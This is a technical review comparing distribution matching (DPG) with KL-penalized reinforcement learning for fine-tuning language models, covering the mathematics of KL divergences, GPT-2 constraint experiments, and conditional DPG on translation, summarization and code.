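# Distribution matching and KL-penalized reinforcement learning compared in experiments on language models

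## Target distributions, divergences and the two training methods

A language model assigns a probability to every text it can produce. Pretraining fits those probabilities to a very large collection of human writing, so the resulting base model reproduces the collection's faults as well as its virtues. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to make the texts they prefer more probable. Sometimes they have good examples for the model to imitate, but often they only have a way to score a text that already exists. The score may come from a classifier for toxic language, a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which of several texts people will choose. The score of a text x is its reward, r(x).

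The two main ways to fine-tune a language model toward a reward are reinforcement learning (RL) and distribution matching. RL trains the model to produce texts with higher average reward, usually with a penalty for departing from the base model. In distribution matching, developers specify the probability each text should have, then train the model to approximate that distribution. RL with the usual penalty is equivalent to distribution matching toward one particular target.

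The base model assigns a text x the probability a(x), and the model in training, which the RL literature calls the policy, assigns it π(x). In a task with prompts, such as translation, each prompt has its own pair of distributions, and the mathematics does not change.

### The penalty and the algorithms

A policy that maximizes expected reward and nothing else puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. If the reward is for avoiding toxic language, that text may be nonsense, an outcome that Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, describe as catastrophic forgetting of the original distribution. The standard remedy is a penalty for leaving the original model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took it over from work that Jaques and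 colleagues had published in 2017 and 2019, and trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on the modified reward

R(x) = r(x) − β·log(π(x)/a(x)).

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own texts is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π‖a), which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence counts against the reward. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to encourage variety, to keep the policy among texts on which the reward model is still reliable and, in their style tasks, to preserve coherence, because they had asked the human labelers to judge only style. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the base model, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold KL(π‖a) at a chosen value.

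They maximized this reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to take several gradient steps on each batch of samples without damaging the policy. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected reward, and an action's advantage is the amount by which its reward exceeds that estimate. PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and clips this objective to remove any incentive to move the ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the clipped version reached a normalized score of 0.82, compared with −0.39 without clipping or a penalty. Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty in place of clipping, which scored 0.74 at best. Their penalty limits how far the policy moves from the previous iteration,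 while the penalty toward the base model limits how far it moves over the whole of training. An implementation can use both.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the value function, typically a network about as large as the policy. For each question the policy produces a group of answers (64 in that work). GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in the answer. It puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, with β = 0.04. Because an answer's advantage is measured only against the other answers in its group, practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward separately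 for each question while β stays fixed, so the effective β differs between questions. In the iterative variant of *DeepSeekMath*, the current policy periodically replaces the reference model, so the KL penalty is then measured from a newer policy.

### Tilted and filtered targets

The tilted target reweights the base model by reward:

p(x) = a(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z,

where the partition function Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Take a prompt with just two possible replies, a plain one with base probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a good one with base probability 0.1 and reward 1. With β = 1 the good reply's weight grows by a factor of e, and its target probability is 23%. With β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the good reply takes 99.96%. A policy that matches the tilted target must therefore favor high reward exponentially, and among texts of equal reward it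 must keep the base model's proportions exactly. If one correct proof was a hundred times likelier than another before training, it remains so.

Both properties affect how varied the outputs are. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum gives some probability to everything the base model could produce, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few outputs. The proof is sound, but it gives little assurance of variety, because that probability may be as small as the 0.04% left to the plain reply above. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes nearly the opposite. It argues that when β is small, or all correct answers receive equal rewards, the target itself commonly puts most of its probability on a few outputs, so a policy that reproduces it perfectly will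 also lack variety.

The filtered target suits a yes/no test b(x), such as whether a text contains a given word or whether a program compiles. It is

p(x) = a(x)·b(x)/Z,

the base model restricted to the texts that pass, with Z now the base model's own rate of passing. A policy that matches it never fails the test and otherwise behaves as the base model does when it happens to pass. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, justify the choice by showing that, of all distributions that always pass, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. A short argument suffices. For any distribution c over passing texts, KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + log(1/Z). The last term is the same for every c, so the minimum lies at c = p. A tilted target with b(x) as its reward approaches the filtered target as β shrinks to zero, but at any positive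 β it leaves failing texts some probability.

Khalifa and colleagues also wanted targets for properties that no single text can have, for example that half of all generated biographies mention a woman. The target then takes the form a(x)·exp(λ·φ(x))/Z, where φ(x) marks the feature and an algorithm searches for the λ that produces the desired share. Because of such cases, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, calls RL from human feedback a special case of distribution matching and distribution matching strictly more general. The difference is a little smaller than that wording suggests, because once λ is known, λ·φ(x) can serve as r(x)/β and KL-penalized RL would have the same target distribution. However, the reward formulation has no step for finding λ.

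### Why KL-penalized RL is a form of distribution matching

KL divergence is not symmetric. For a target p and a policy π, the forward KL is KL(p‖π), the average of log(p(x)/π(x)) over texts from the target. The reverse KL is KL(π‖p), the average of log(π(x)/p(x)) over texts from the policy. Korbak and colleagues proved that maximizing the penalized reward is the same problem as minimizing reverse KL to the tilted target. Substitute the definition of p into the reverse KL:

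KL(π‖p) = E_π[log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β + log Z]

= log Z − (1/β)·E_π[r(x) − β·log(π(x)/a(x))].

E_π denotes an average over texts sampled from the policy. The bracket in the last line is Ziegler's modified reward, log Z does not depend on the policy, and β is positive. Raising the average penalized reward therefore lowers the reverse KL proportionally, so the same policy is best for both. If the policy can be any distribution, the best one is p. Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned this optimal policy without deriving it.

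An engineer who chooses a reward model and a β has therefore implicitly chosen a target distribution. Korbak and colleagues consider this a drawback because the target is restricted in form and β has no clear meaning of its own. The theorem applies to the objective, however, and doesn't predict how close a given run of PPO or GRPO will get to the optimum.

### The DPG gradient

The usual algorithm on the other side is the distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimizes forward KL to an explicit target. Its update closely resembles that of ordinary RL. For a fixed reward, the policy gradient is

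∇E_π[r(x)] = Σ r(x)·∇π(x) = E_π[r(x)·∇log π(x)],

because ∇π(x) = π(x)·∇log π(x). In practice the algorithm samples texts, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. For forward KL, only the term that contains the policy matters:

∇KL(p‖π) = −Σ p(x)·∇log π(x) = −E_π[(p(x)/π(x))·∇log π(x)].

The middle expression requires texts drawn from the target, which are often hard to get because p(x) is a formula for scoring texts and gives no direct way to generate them. For a filtered target, rejection sampling works by drawing texts from the base model and discarding those that fail the test. This takes about 1/Z draws per text kept, which is slow when few texts pass, and more complex targets need more elaborate methods. The last step avoids the problem through importance sampling, which draws texts from the policy and weights each by p(x)/π(x), the factor by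 which the policy under-produces it. Another sampler q can replace the policy if the weight is changed to p(x)/q(x). Khalifa and colleagues start with the base model as q and replace it with the current policy whenever the policy has moved closer to the target. They note that if q equaled p, DPG would reduce to ordinary supervised training on samples from the target instead of a dataset.

| Method | Weight on ∇log π(x) for a sampled text | Effect of the update |
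|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | r(x) | raises expected reward |
| KL-penalized RL | r(x) − β·log(π(x)/a(x)) | lowers KL(π‖p) for the tilted target |
| DPG | p(x)/π(x) | lowers KL(p‖π) for the chosen target |

The weight p(x)/π(x) takes the place of the reward, so it is called a pseudo-reward. DPG does not maximize its average, which is fixed at E_π[p(x)/π(x)] = Σ p(x) = 1 for any policy that gives every text some probability. (This constant is also a convenient baseline for reducing the variance of the updates.) Korbak and colleagues point out that when a reward depends on the policy's parameters, the gradient of its average has two parts, one from the change in the policy's samples and one from the change in the reward itself. In KL-penalized RL the reward also depends on the policy, through log π(x), but the second part averages to zero, so the ordinary policy gradient is correct. For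 the pseudo-reward, the second part is exactly the negative of the first, and the two cancel. DPG keeps only the first part, and following it lowers the forward KL. As the policy approaches the target, all the weights approach 1 and the average update vanishes.

Forward KL cannot be computed exactly over all possible texts, but the policy's own samples give an unbiased estimate of its gradient up to the constant Z, which training can absorb into the learning rate. The estimate is noisy because a text that the target favors and the policy almost never produces gets a very large weight when it is sampled. This qualifies the claim in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) that forward KL is the ideal remedy for lost variety but intractable. The paper observes that reverse KL needs only samples from the policy, and proposes to match distributions within each group of sampled answers instead.

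### A target with three outcomes

The practical difference between the two directions shows in a case small enough to compute by hand. Let there be three possible texts, A, B and C, with target probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. A narrow policy has settled almost entirely on A. A broad policy gives all three texts the same chance. With natural logarithms, the divergences are:

| Policy | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
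|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Broad | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The broad policy has a much lower forward KL, and the narrow policy has a slightly lower reverse KL. The narrow policy's forward KL is high because it produces C only 1% of the time, while the target produces it 49% of the time. C contributes 0.49·log 49, or 1.91, and the terms for A and B bring the total down to 1.58. B raises the broad policy's reverse KL because the policy produces it a third of the time, while the target rarely does. If C were a good answer and B gibberish, the policy with the lower forward KL would often produce both, and the one with the lower reverse KL would rarely produce either. DPG is noisy under the narrow policy because C has a pseudo-reward of 49 but doesn't appear at all in more than a third of 100-sample batches.

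Forward KL goes to infinity as the policy's probability for any outcome in the target goes to zero, whereas under reverse KL an outcome that the policy never produces contributes nothing. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, draws this contrast and concludes that under reverse KL a policy can collapse to a single mode without penalty. That conclusion is wrong, because probability taken from C has to be added to other outcomes, and a policy that produced only A would have a reverse KL of log(1/0.49), about 0.71. In general, the reverse KL of a policy confined to a set of texts is at least the logarithm of one over the set's probability under the target. It can be as low as log 2, about 0.69, for a policy that drops half of the target, but it is 46 for one that collapses onto a single text among 10²⁰ equally probable ones. *TMPO* also derives a guarantee of coverage from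 Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the gap in any outcome's probability by the square root of half the KL divergence. It presents this guarantee as something reverse KL cannot offer, but the inequality holds for both directions of KL. The two divergences still rank imperfect policies differently, because reverse KL stays finite where forward KL does not.

A policy free to take any three probabilities would match the target of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 exactly, with a divergence of zero in either direction. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, explain that if the policy can represent the target exactly, every divergence has its minimum there. Otherwise, the best policy may depend strongly on the divergence. They add that the choice can affect training even when the optimum is the same, since some divergences may make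 it easier for gradient descent to find good solutions. Real language models cannot represent most targets exactly, and their training stops early, so the choice of direction usually matters.

Of the two KL divergences, only forward KL works with the filtered target. A standard language model gives every text a probability above zero, but the filtered target gives failing texts exactly zero. The ratio π(x)/p(x) is therefore infinite for those texts, which makes reverse KL infinite however good the policy is. Forward KL stays finite because it averages only over texts that have positive probability under the target. Go and colleagues could therefore neither minimize nor measure reverse KL on their filtered targets. An experimenter who wants to run KL-penalized RL on a yes/no test has to use the test result as a reward, which changes the target.

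### What a comparison can vary

An experiment that compares KL-penalized PPO with DPG on a filtered target changes the target (tilted or filtered), the divergence (reverse or forward) and the optimizer all at once. If DPG keeps more variety, any of the three could be the reason. Go and colleagues criticized earlier work for largely failing to separate the form of the target from the algorithm that approximates it. Their framework lets an experimenter hold the target fixed while changing the divergence.

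The optimizer also matters. It includes the clipping, the value function, the batch size and the source of the samples, and the source of the samples can decide a result by itself. In *DeepSeekMath*, one version of a 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on correct answers sampled from the initial model, and another on correct answers sampled from the current policy. The two performed about equally early on, but the second was clearly better later. However, changing the optimizer cannot restore diversity that the target distribution lacks. In the 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective causes the loss of diversity by construction, whichever algorithm optimizes it, and they propose rescaling the rewards so that the target covers all the high-reward regions.

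A second confusion is easier to fall into, because the same words, forward and reverse KL, describe two different quantities. A divergence can measure the distance between the policy and a target, as in DPG. It can also serve as a penalty toward the base model, added to a reward. Reversing the direction in the first case leaves the target where it was. Reversing it in the second case moves the target. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) works out where it goes. Maximizing E_π[r(x)] − β·KL(a‖π) yields

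π(x) = β·a(x)/(λ − r(x)),

where λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential has disappeared. In the example of the two replies with β = 0.1, the usual penalty left the plain reply 0.04%, and the forward penalty leaves it about 9%. That is a gentler target, though hardly a safe one: the same derivation shows that the best-rewarded outcome takes over here too once the reward gap is large enough relative to β.

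Evidence about KL penalties therefore does not carry over to training toward a target distribution. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both directions of KL as penalties toward the reference model while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, and reverse KL did better. According to the paper, this was probably because forward KL kept the entropy higher than is useful for such problems. The result shows which penalty suits that task, but it is not evidence against minimizing forward KL to an explicit target, which the experiment did not test.

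### How experimenters measure the result

Constraint satisfaction is the share of the policy's texts that have the desired feature, E_π[φ(x)]. Where the reward is a number, the average reward serves the same purpose. Used alone, either measure overrates a policy that repeats one successful text. Papers on distribution matching usually also report the forward KL from the target p, which they estimate by importance sampling because direct samples from p are often unavailable.

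The KL divergence from the base model, KL(π‖a), measures how far the policy has moved from that model. Khalifa and colleagues point out that it also captures variety indirectly, since a policy concentrated on a few sequences has a high divergence from GPT-2. A smaller divergence is not always better, because the filtered target has a divergence of log(1/Z) from the base model. For a word that appears in one text out of a thousand, this is 6.9, and a policy with a much smaller divergence has not learned to produce the word reliably.

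Entropy, the average of −log π(x) over the policy's texts, measures spread directly. Go and colleagues divide it by the number of tokens so that length does not dominate. Distinct-n measures how rarely sequences of n words repeat within one text. Self-BLEU measures each text's overlap with the policy's other texts, using a metric borrowed from machine translation, and a lower score means more variety. Khalifa and colleagues reported Self-BLEU alongside the customary Distinct-n because a policy that produces the same well-written sentence every time scores very well on Distinct-n but very badly on Self-BLEU. None of these measures distinguishes useful variety from noise, so random words would score well on all three.

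When answers are either right or wrong, pass@k avoids that weakness. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 measures precision, and pass@k at large k measures coverage, the range of problems the model can solve. Suppose one model always solves the same 60 problems out of 100 and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving each of the 100 on each attempt. The first has a pass@k of 60% for every k. The second starts at 10% and reaches about 99% at k = 50. Fine-tuning can move a model from the second pattern toward the first, so that accuracy on a single attempt improves while accuracy over many attempts declines. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes this as a frequent outcome of RL with automatically checked answers.

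## GPT-2 with word, topic and sentiment constraints

In 2020 Khalifa and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of DPG and KL-penalized RL, on the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters). The model wrote texts of 25 or 40 tokens without a prompt, and each text either passed or failed a test. Of the 17 tests, nine required a particular word, ranging from "US", which GPT-2 used in seven texts out of 1,000, down to "amusing", which it used in six out of 100,000. Four required at least one word from a topic list (kitchen, fantasy, politics or computers). In the remaining four, a classifier had to label the text positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait.

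The experiments compared DPG, which trained the model to match the filtered target, with three baselines. The first was REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for a passing text, 0 for a failing one, and no penalty for diverging from GPT-2. The second also used REINFORCE, but it maximized the target's unnormalized score, a(x)·b(x), instead of matching the distribution that score defines, as DPG did. The third was the PPO method of Ziegler and colleagues, with the pass/fail reward and a KL penalty for diverging from GPT-2.

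### A sampler that follows the policy

DPG gives zero weight to texts that fail the constraint, so it learns only from those that pass, which are rare at first. "Vampire" occurs in about nine of every 100,000 GPT-2 texts, so a batch of 2,048 contains 0.18 such texts on average. Five out of six batches contain none and leave the model unchanged.

For this reason, Khalifa and colleagues replace the sampler q with the policy whenever the policy is closer to the target. After every 20,480 samples, the algorithm estimates the forward KL from the target to the policy and from the target to q, using the texts it has just drawn and a running average of Z. Each replacement makes passing texts more common in the next round. To test this step, they trained with and without it on "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", with three random seeds each. Training was much faster with the step, and the advantage was larger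 for rarer words. Using total variation distance instead of KL in the comparison made little difference.

DPG also differs from REINFORCE in its weights p(x)/q(x). While q is still GPT-2, a(x)·b(x)/q(x) equals b(x), so both algorithms make the same average update at the start. After that, REINFORCE continues to give every passing text a weight of 1, however common it has become, so a text that appears more often in the samples receives still more reinforcement. DPG gives a passing text only a thousandth of that weight if the sampler now produces it a thousand times as often as GPT-2 did.

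### What the four methods wrote

REINFORCE learned to satisfy the constraints fully early in training, but it wrote gibberish. For "Vampire" it mostly repeated the word to the end of the text. The version that maximized a(x)·b(x) had the highest score for a single text, the most probable one that satisfies the constraint, and for "very positive" it produced the same sentence in all 10,000 samples.

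PPO did much better than either. Averaged over the 17 tests, it satisfied the constraint slightly more often than DPG, but its samples were less diverse and its training was far less stable. DPG stayed closest to GPT-2 and came closest to the filtered target. When training stopped, DPG satisfied the constraint well under 100% of the time, but that percentage was still rising.

PPO's loss of variety was clearest in the "very positive" test. In 10,000 samples, PPO wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" 4,418 times. Another sentence, also apparently from a local news site, appeared 3,560 times, so the two made up 80% of the output. The a(x)·b(x) version of REINFORCE had also settled on the first sentence. GPT-2 had probably memorized both as website boilerplate, and a KL penalty only weakly discourages repeating memorized text. If GPT-2 gives a text one chance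 in 10,000, a policy can produce it half the time at a KL of only about 4. The DPG samples that Khalifa and colleagues print for this test each occurred once.

However, this was among PPO's worst cases. They count five of 17 tests in which PPO showed the same lack of variety. They also compared the vocabulary of 4,000 passing texts per test from each method, and DPG's was the richest. PPO could fail in the opposite way on rare words, by not learning the task. For "Wikileaks", the word appeared in none of PPO's eight random samples and in all eight of DPG's.

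Khalifa and colleagues also investigated why DPG did not fully satisfy its constraints. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". These are samples from the filtered target, so supervised training on them should approach it without DPG's sampling noise. The model with the lowest loss on 500 held-out texts used the word only 56% of the time. Further training raised that share but made the model memorize its examples. Memorization probably set in early because there were only about 4,100 training texts, so 56% is not necessarily the most GPT-2 could reach. Still, the result suggests that DPG's sampling was not the main reason it fell short.

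Forward KL itself is part of the explanation. If a share s of the policy's texts pass, then for a filtered target

KL(p‖π) = log(1/s) + KL(p‖π_pass),

where π_pass is the policy's distribution over its passing texts. A policy that fails half the time therefore loses only log 2, or 0.69, on the first term. If GPT-2 can reduce its failures only by narrowing the range of its passing texts, the second term may rise by more than the first falls, and DPG will then leave the failures alone.

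### Half of all biographies

Khalifa and colleagues also tested targets that fix the share of texts with some feature. They trained GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies and used a rule that counts pronouns to identify which of its generated biographies were about women. Only 7.4% were, and they wanted to raise the share to 50%. A reward for each biography of a woman, with no penalty, would push the share toward 100%, so they used DPG with the exponential target and a fitted λ. After training, the share was 35.6% according to their text and 36.7% according to their table.

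The policy may have come closer to its target than these figures suggest. The search for λ stopped once the squared error in the share of women fell below 0.01, so the share could still be off by up to ten percentage points. Because the search began from 7.4%, it could have ended at a target with only about 40% women, which DPG would have missed by three or four points.

A second experiment set target shares for four groups at once. Artists rose from about 10% of biographies to 31.6%, against a target of 40%, and athletes fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, against a target of 10%. People in business and politics, who were meant to stay near 10%, ended at 10.2%. Scientists rose from 1.5% to only about 20%, against a target of 40%. The tolerance cannot explain the whole shortfall, because it still guaranteed scientists a target share of roughly 30% or more. Four further experiments required every biography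 to come from one profession and half of them to be about women. Between 75% and 93% came from the right profession, and between 29% and 38% were about women. Both figures were lowest for scientists, who were also the rarest group to begin with.

None of these experiments included an RL baseline, although the fitted λ would have allowed a fair comparison. For example, with a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman and β fixed at about 0.40, the optimal policy under KL-penalized RL generates biographies of women exactly 50% of the time.

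### Subtracting the partition function

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues returned to these experiments and added a baseline, a number subtracted from every reward, to DPG. They considered DPG's gradient as noisy as that of ordinary RL, where a baseline is the usual remedy. The natural choice of baseline is the average reward. In practice, DPG uses the unnormalized score P(x) = a(x)·b(x), so its pseudo-reward is P(x)/π(x), the average is Z, and the new weight is P(x)/π(x) − Z.

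Subtracting Z leaves the average update unchanged because

E_π[Z·∇log π(x)] = Z·Σ π(x)·∇log π(x) = Z·∇Σ π(x) = 0.

The last sum is the total probability of all texts, which equals 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so its gradient is zero. When the texts come from another sampler q, the baseline becomes Z·π(x)/q(x), and the same argument holds. Z never changes, so DPG can estimate it from all the samples drawn since training began. This is an advantage over RL, where the average reward changes with every update.

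The baseline changes individual updates a great deal. Without it, no weight is ever negative, so the algorithm raises the probability of the passing texts it samples and lowers that of other texts only indirectly. Even when the model matches the target and every weight equals Z, each batch moves the model in a random direction. With the baseline, failing texts get a negative weight and lose probability directly, and at the target every weight is zero, so the model does not change.

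Korbak and colleagues measured the baseline's benefit by training on "amazing" at four batch sizes. With the baseline, DPG needed one million samples before half its texts contained the word when it used batches of 256, and four million when it used batches of 2,048. The original DPG never reached 50% with batches of 256. The smaller batches required fewer samples but more updates, about 3,900 compared with about 1,950, so they help most when sampling and scoring texts takes most of the training compute. In runs with three seeds, the variance of the gradient and of the weights was also lower with the baseline.

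### The 2022 results, task by task

The rerun covered ten tasks, all with GPT-2 of the same size. Six were pass/fail tests, on which Korbak and colleagues compared both versions of DPG with REINFORCE and PPO. The other four specified what share of texts should have given features, as in the biography experiments, and were run only with the two versions of DPG. Every method now used the same batch size of 512 and trained for 4,500 batches, or about 2.3 million texts. The table gives the final results for PPO and for DPG with the baseline. The GPT-2 column gives the forward KL before training. For a filtered target, this equals log(1/Z), the smallest KL from GPT-2 that a model can have if it always passes the test.

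| Test | GPT-2: KL(p‖a) | PPO: passes | PPO: KL(π‖a) | PPO: KL(p‖π) | DPG: passes | DPG: KL(π‖a) | DPG: KL(p‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 6.02 | 82% | 5.88 | 4.56 | 69% | 4.74 | 2.10 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 8.54 | 68% | 6.03 | 0.00 | 77% | 7.53 | 2.21 |
| Science list | 2.79 | 100% | 5.88 | 6.10 | 54% | 2.11 | 1.78 |
| Politics list | 2.65 | 100% | 5.92 | 8.46 | 49% | 1.35 | 2.01 |
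| Positive | 2.06 | 98% | 5.98 | 5.70 | 60% | 1.88 | 1.67 |
| Negative | 2.14 | 95% | 6.00 | 6.12 | 51% | 1.63 | 1.66 |

On the two topics and two sentiments, PPO passed at least 95% of the time and DPG about half the time, a much larger gap than PPO's slight advantage in the 2020 averages. The loss of variety looks smaller than in 2020. On those four tests, PPO's Self-BLEU-5 (higher means more overlap between texts) was 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.86 to 0.88 for DPG and about 0.81 for the untrained model. On the two single words, the two methods' scores were within 0.01 of each other, and measures of repetition within a text barely differed on any of the six tests. The five PPO texts printed for "amazing" are fluent, and each occurred once in 10,000 samples. REINFORCE passed every time on all six tests, but its KL from GPT-2 was between 65 and 117. On these figures, someone who needed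 a model that reliably writes about science would choose PPO.

The forward KL gives the opposite ranking. On the four topic and sentiment tests, PPO finished further from the target than GPT-2 had been before any training. Forward KL splits into one term for failures and another for the mixture of passing texts. On the science list, PPO always passed, so its whole forward KL of 6.10 comes from producing passing texts in the wrong proportions. Failures account for about 0.62 of DPG's 1.78. DPG should win on this measure because it minimizes forward KL, but it is still striking that PPO did worse than the untrained model, since PPO's penalty is meant to keep it close to GPT-2.

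These forward KLs are estimates, and at least one is wrong. PPO's 0.00 on "WikiLeaks" would mean a perfect match with the target, but PPO passes only 68% of the time, so its forward KL must be at least log(1/0.68), or 0.39. The base rates are also inconsistent. In the text, Korbak and colleagues put "amazing" at one in 10,000 and "WikiLeaks" at one in 100,000, while the first column of the table implies about 24 and 2 in 10,000. The table's rates are more credible, because if "WikiLeaks" had a base rate of one in 100,000, a model that passed 68% of the time would need a KL from GPT-2 of at least 7.2, and PPO's was 6.03.

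### PPO's moving target

By the equivalence between penalized reward and reverse KL, PPO was aiming at a tilted target and DPG at a filtered one. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the tilted target passes at the rate

s = Z·e^(1/β) / (Z·e^(1/β) + 1 − Z),

which depends heavily on both β and the base rate Z:

| Base rate Z | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
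| 0.001 | 13% | 96% | >99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.5% | 69% | >99.9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.15% | 18% | >99.9% |

Samples from the filtered target always satisfy the constraint, whatever the base rate. A perfect run of PPO at β = 0.1 would nearly match a perfect run of DPG on a word found in 1 of every 1,000 texts, but would look like a failure on a word found in 1 of every 100,000, because of the choice of β rather than a flaw in RL.

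Both Khalifa and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues started β at 0.2 and let a controller adjust it to hold PPO's KL from GPT-2 at 6.0. In Ziegler and colleagues' original design, the controller changes β by up to 2% per update, lowering it when the KL is too small and raising it when the KL is too large. Neither comparison reports the later values of β. With β at 0.2, the optimal policy for the "Wikileaks" constraint in the 2020 experiments uses the word only about 1% of the time, so PPO's initial objective gave little reward for learning to use it.

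Because of the controller, the KL setting of 6.0 was what shaped the results. PPO ended with a KL between 5.88 and 6.03 on all six tests in the rerun. This was about right for "amazing", where passing every time requires a KL of 6.02. It was too low for "WikiLeaks", where passing every time requires 8.54 and no model with a KL of 6.0 can pass more than about 77% of the time. PPO's 68% was fairly close to that maximum. DPG had no limit on its KL, which reached 7.53, so its better result on this word is weak evidence about which algorithm is stronger.

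The KL setting of 6.0 was too high for the topic and sentiment tests. Passing every time requires a KL between 2.1 and 2.8, and the tilted target never exceeds that, however small β becomes. Because the KL stayed below 6.0, the controller kept lowering β until the penalty was too weak to keep the policy close to GPT-2. PPO then drifted away, much as plain REINFORCE does, until it reached 6.0. Korbak and colleagues describe the penalty as an upper bound on the deviation from GPT-2, but on these four tests the controller also pushed the policy up to that bound. PPO's greater distance from GPT-2 was therefore a consequence of the settings, and some of its lost variety probably was too. A fixed β of 0.1 would have suited these tests far better, but neither comparison includes such a run. On the science list, the optimum for that β passes 99.9% of the time at a KL of about 2.8.

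However, the mismatch between targets does not explain the repeated sentences. Every passing text earns the same reward, so the tilted and filtered targets give passing texts the same relative probabilities. At any β, the tilted target would produce one sentence about journalism 4,418 times in 10,000 only if GPT-2 already wrote it in nearly half of its very positive texts. The repetition must come from the direction of the KL, PPO as an optimizer or the controller, and these experiments cannot separate these causes.

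Some of the other settings in 2020 also favored DPG. DPG used batches of 2,048 and PPO used batches of 256 for the same number of updates, so DPG learned from eight times as many texts. The appendix gives 3,000 updates, which would mean about 770,000 texts for PPO, but the main text gives 30,000 updates. Ziegler and colleagues had trained on two million texts. PPO learned "WikiLeaks" in the rerun, which removed this imbalance, and this suggests that a shortage of samples contributed to the earlier failure. Both comparisons trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had turned it off for the policy. PPO depends on the ratio between a text's new and old probabilities, and dropout can add noise to that ratio, so it may have caused some of the instability that both groups report.

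The last difficulty is that some of the differences may be due to chance. Korbak and colleagues claim that the baseline improves constraint satisfaction, stability and sample efficiency, but they give no error bars across random seeds. In a checklist attached to the paper, they call the variance between seeds negligible, without figures, although they also describe PPO's training as very unstable. They add that single seeds are standard practice because each run takes so much computation, and theirs took about five days each on two GPUs. Adding the baseline raised satisfaction on seven of the ten tasks, often by only one or two points, which could easily be noise. In their table, it also brought DPG closer to the target on nine tasks, not on all ten as they report. On the task that combined sports with gender balance, the forward KL rose from 0.24 to 0.87. PPO's lead of 38 to 51 points on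 topics and sentiments is much too large to be explained by the choice of seed.

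## Translation, summarization and code with constraints

The GPT-2 experiments did not use prompts, although people usually prompt language models. In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) extended DPG to models that answer a prompt, calling the method conditional DPG. They tested it on four pass/fail rules. Models had to write numbers as digits in French translations, include names from the article in news summaries, and write Python functions that compiled or, in a separate experiment, followed the PEP8 style guide. For translation and summarization they trained T5-small, a small text-to-text model, and for code the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, an open model with the same architecture as GPT-3. The baselines were again REINFORCE and the KL-penalized PPO of Ziegler and colleagues. No method used reference translations,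 summaries or function bodies during training.

### A partition function for each prompt

For a prompt c, the filtered target is

p(x|c) = a(x|c)·b(x,c)/Z_c,

where Z_c is the base model's pass rate on that prompt. The rate can differ widely. An article full of politicians makes it easy to write a summary with four correct names, and an article about the weather makes it hard. Conditional DPG minimizes the forward KL averaged over prompts, so it gives each sampled answer the weight

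a(x|c)·b(x,c)/(Z_c·π(x|c)).

DPG could absorb Z into the learning rate because it had no prompts, but when there are prompts, failing to divide by Z_c changes how much the model learns from each one. Without that division, the weights for a prompt average Z_c, so a prompt with a 50% pass rate would have fifty times as much influence as one with a 1% pass rate.

Korbak and colleagues estimate Z_c by sampling M answers to the prompt from the current policy and averaging a(x|c)·b(x,c)/π(x|c) over them. Each batch had 32 prompts, with M = 32 for T5 and M = 64 for GPT-Neo.

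With so few samples, the correction is only partial. The estimate comes from the same answers it rescales, so the weights for a prompt add up to M if any answer passes, and the prompt contributes nothing if none does. At the start of training, with M = 32, a prompt with a 10% pass rate contributes 97% of the times it comes up, and one with a 0.1% pass rate contributes 3% of the time. The estimate therefore reduces a hundredfold imbalance between these two prompts to about thirtyfold, and the remaining imbalance disappears only as the policy learns to pass.

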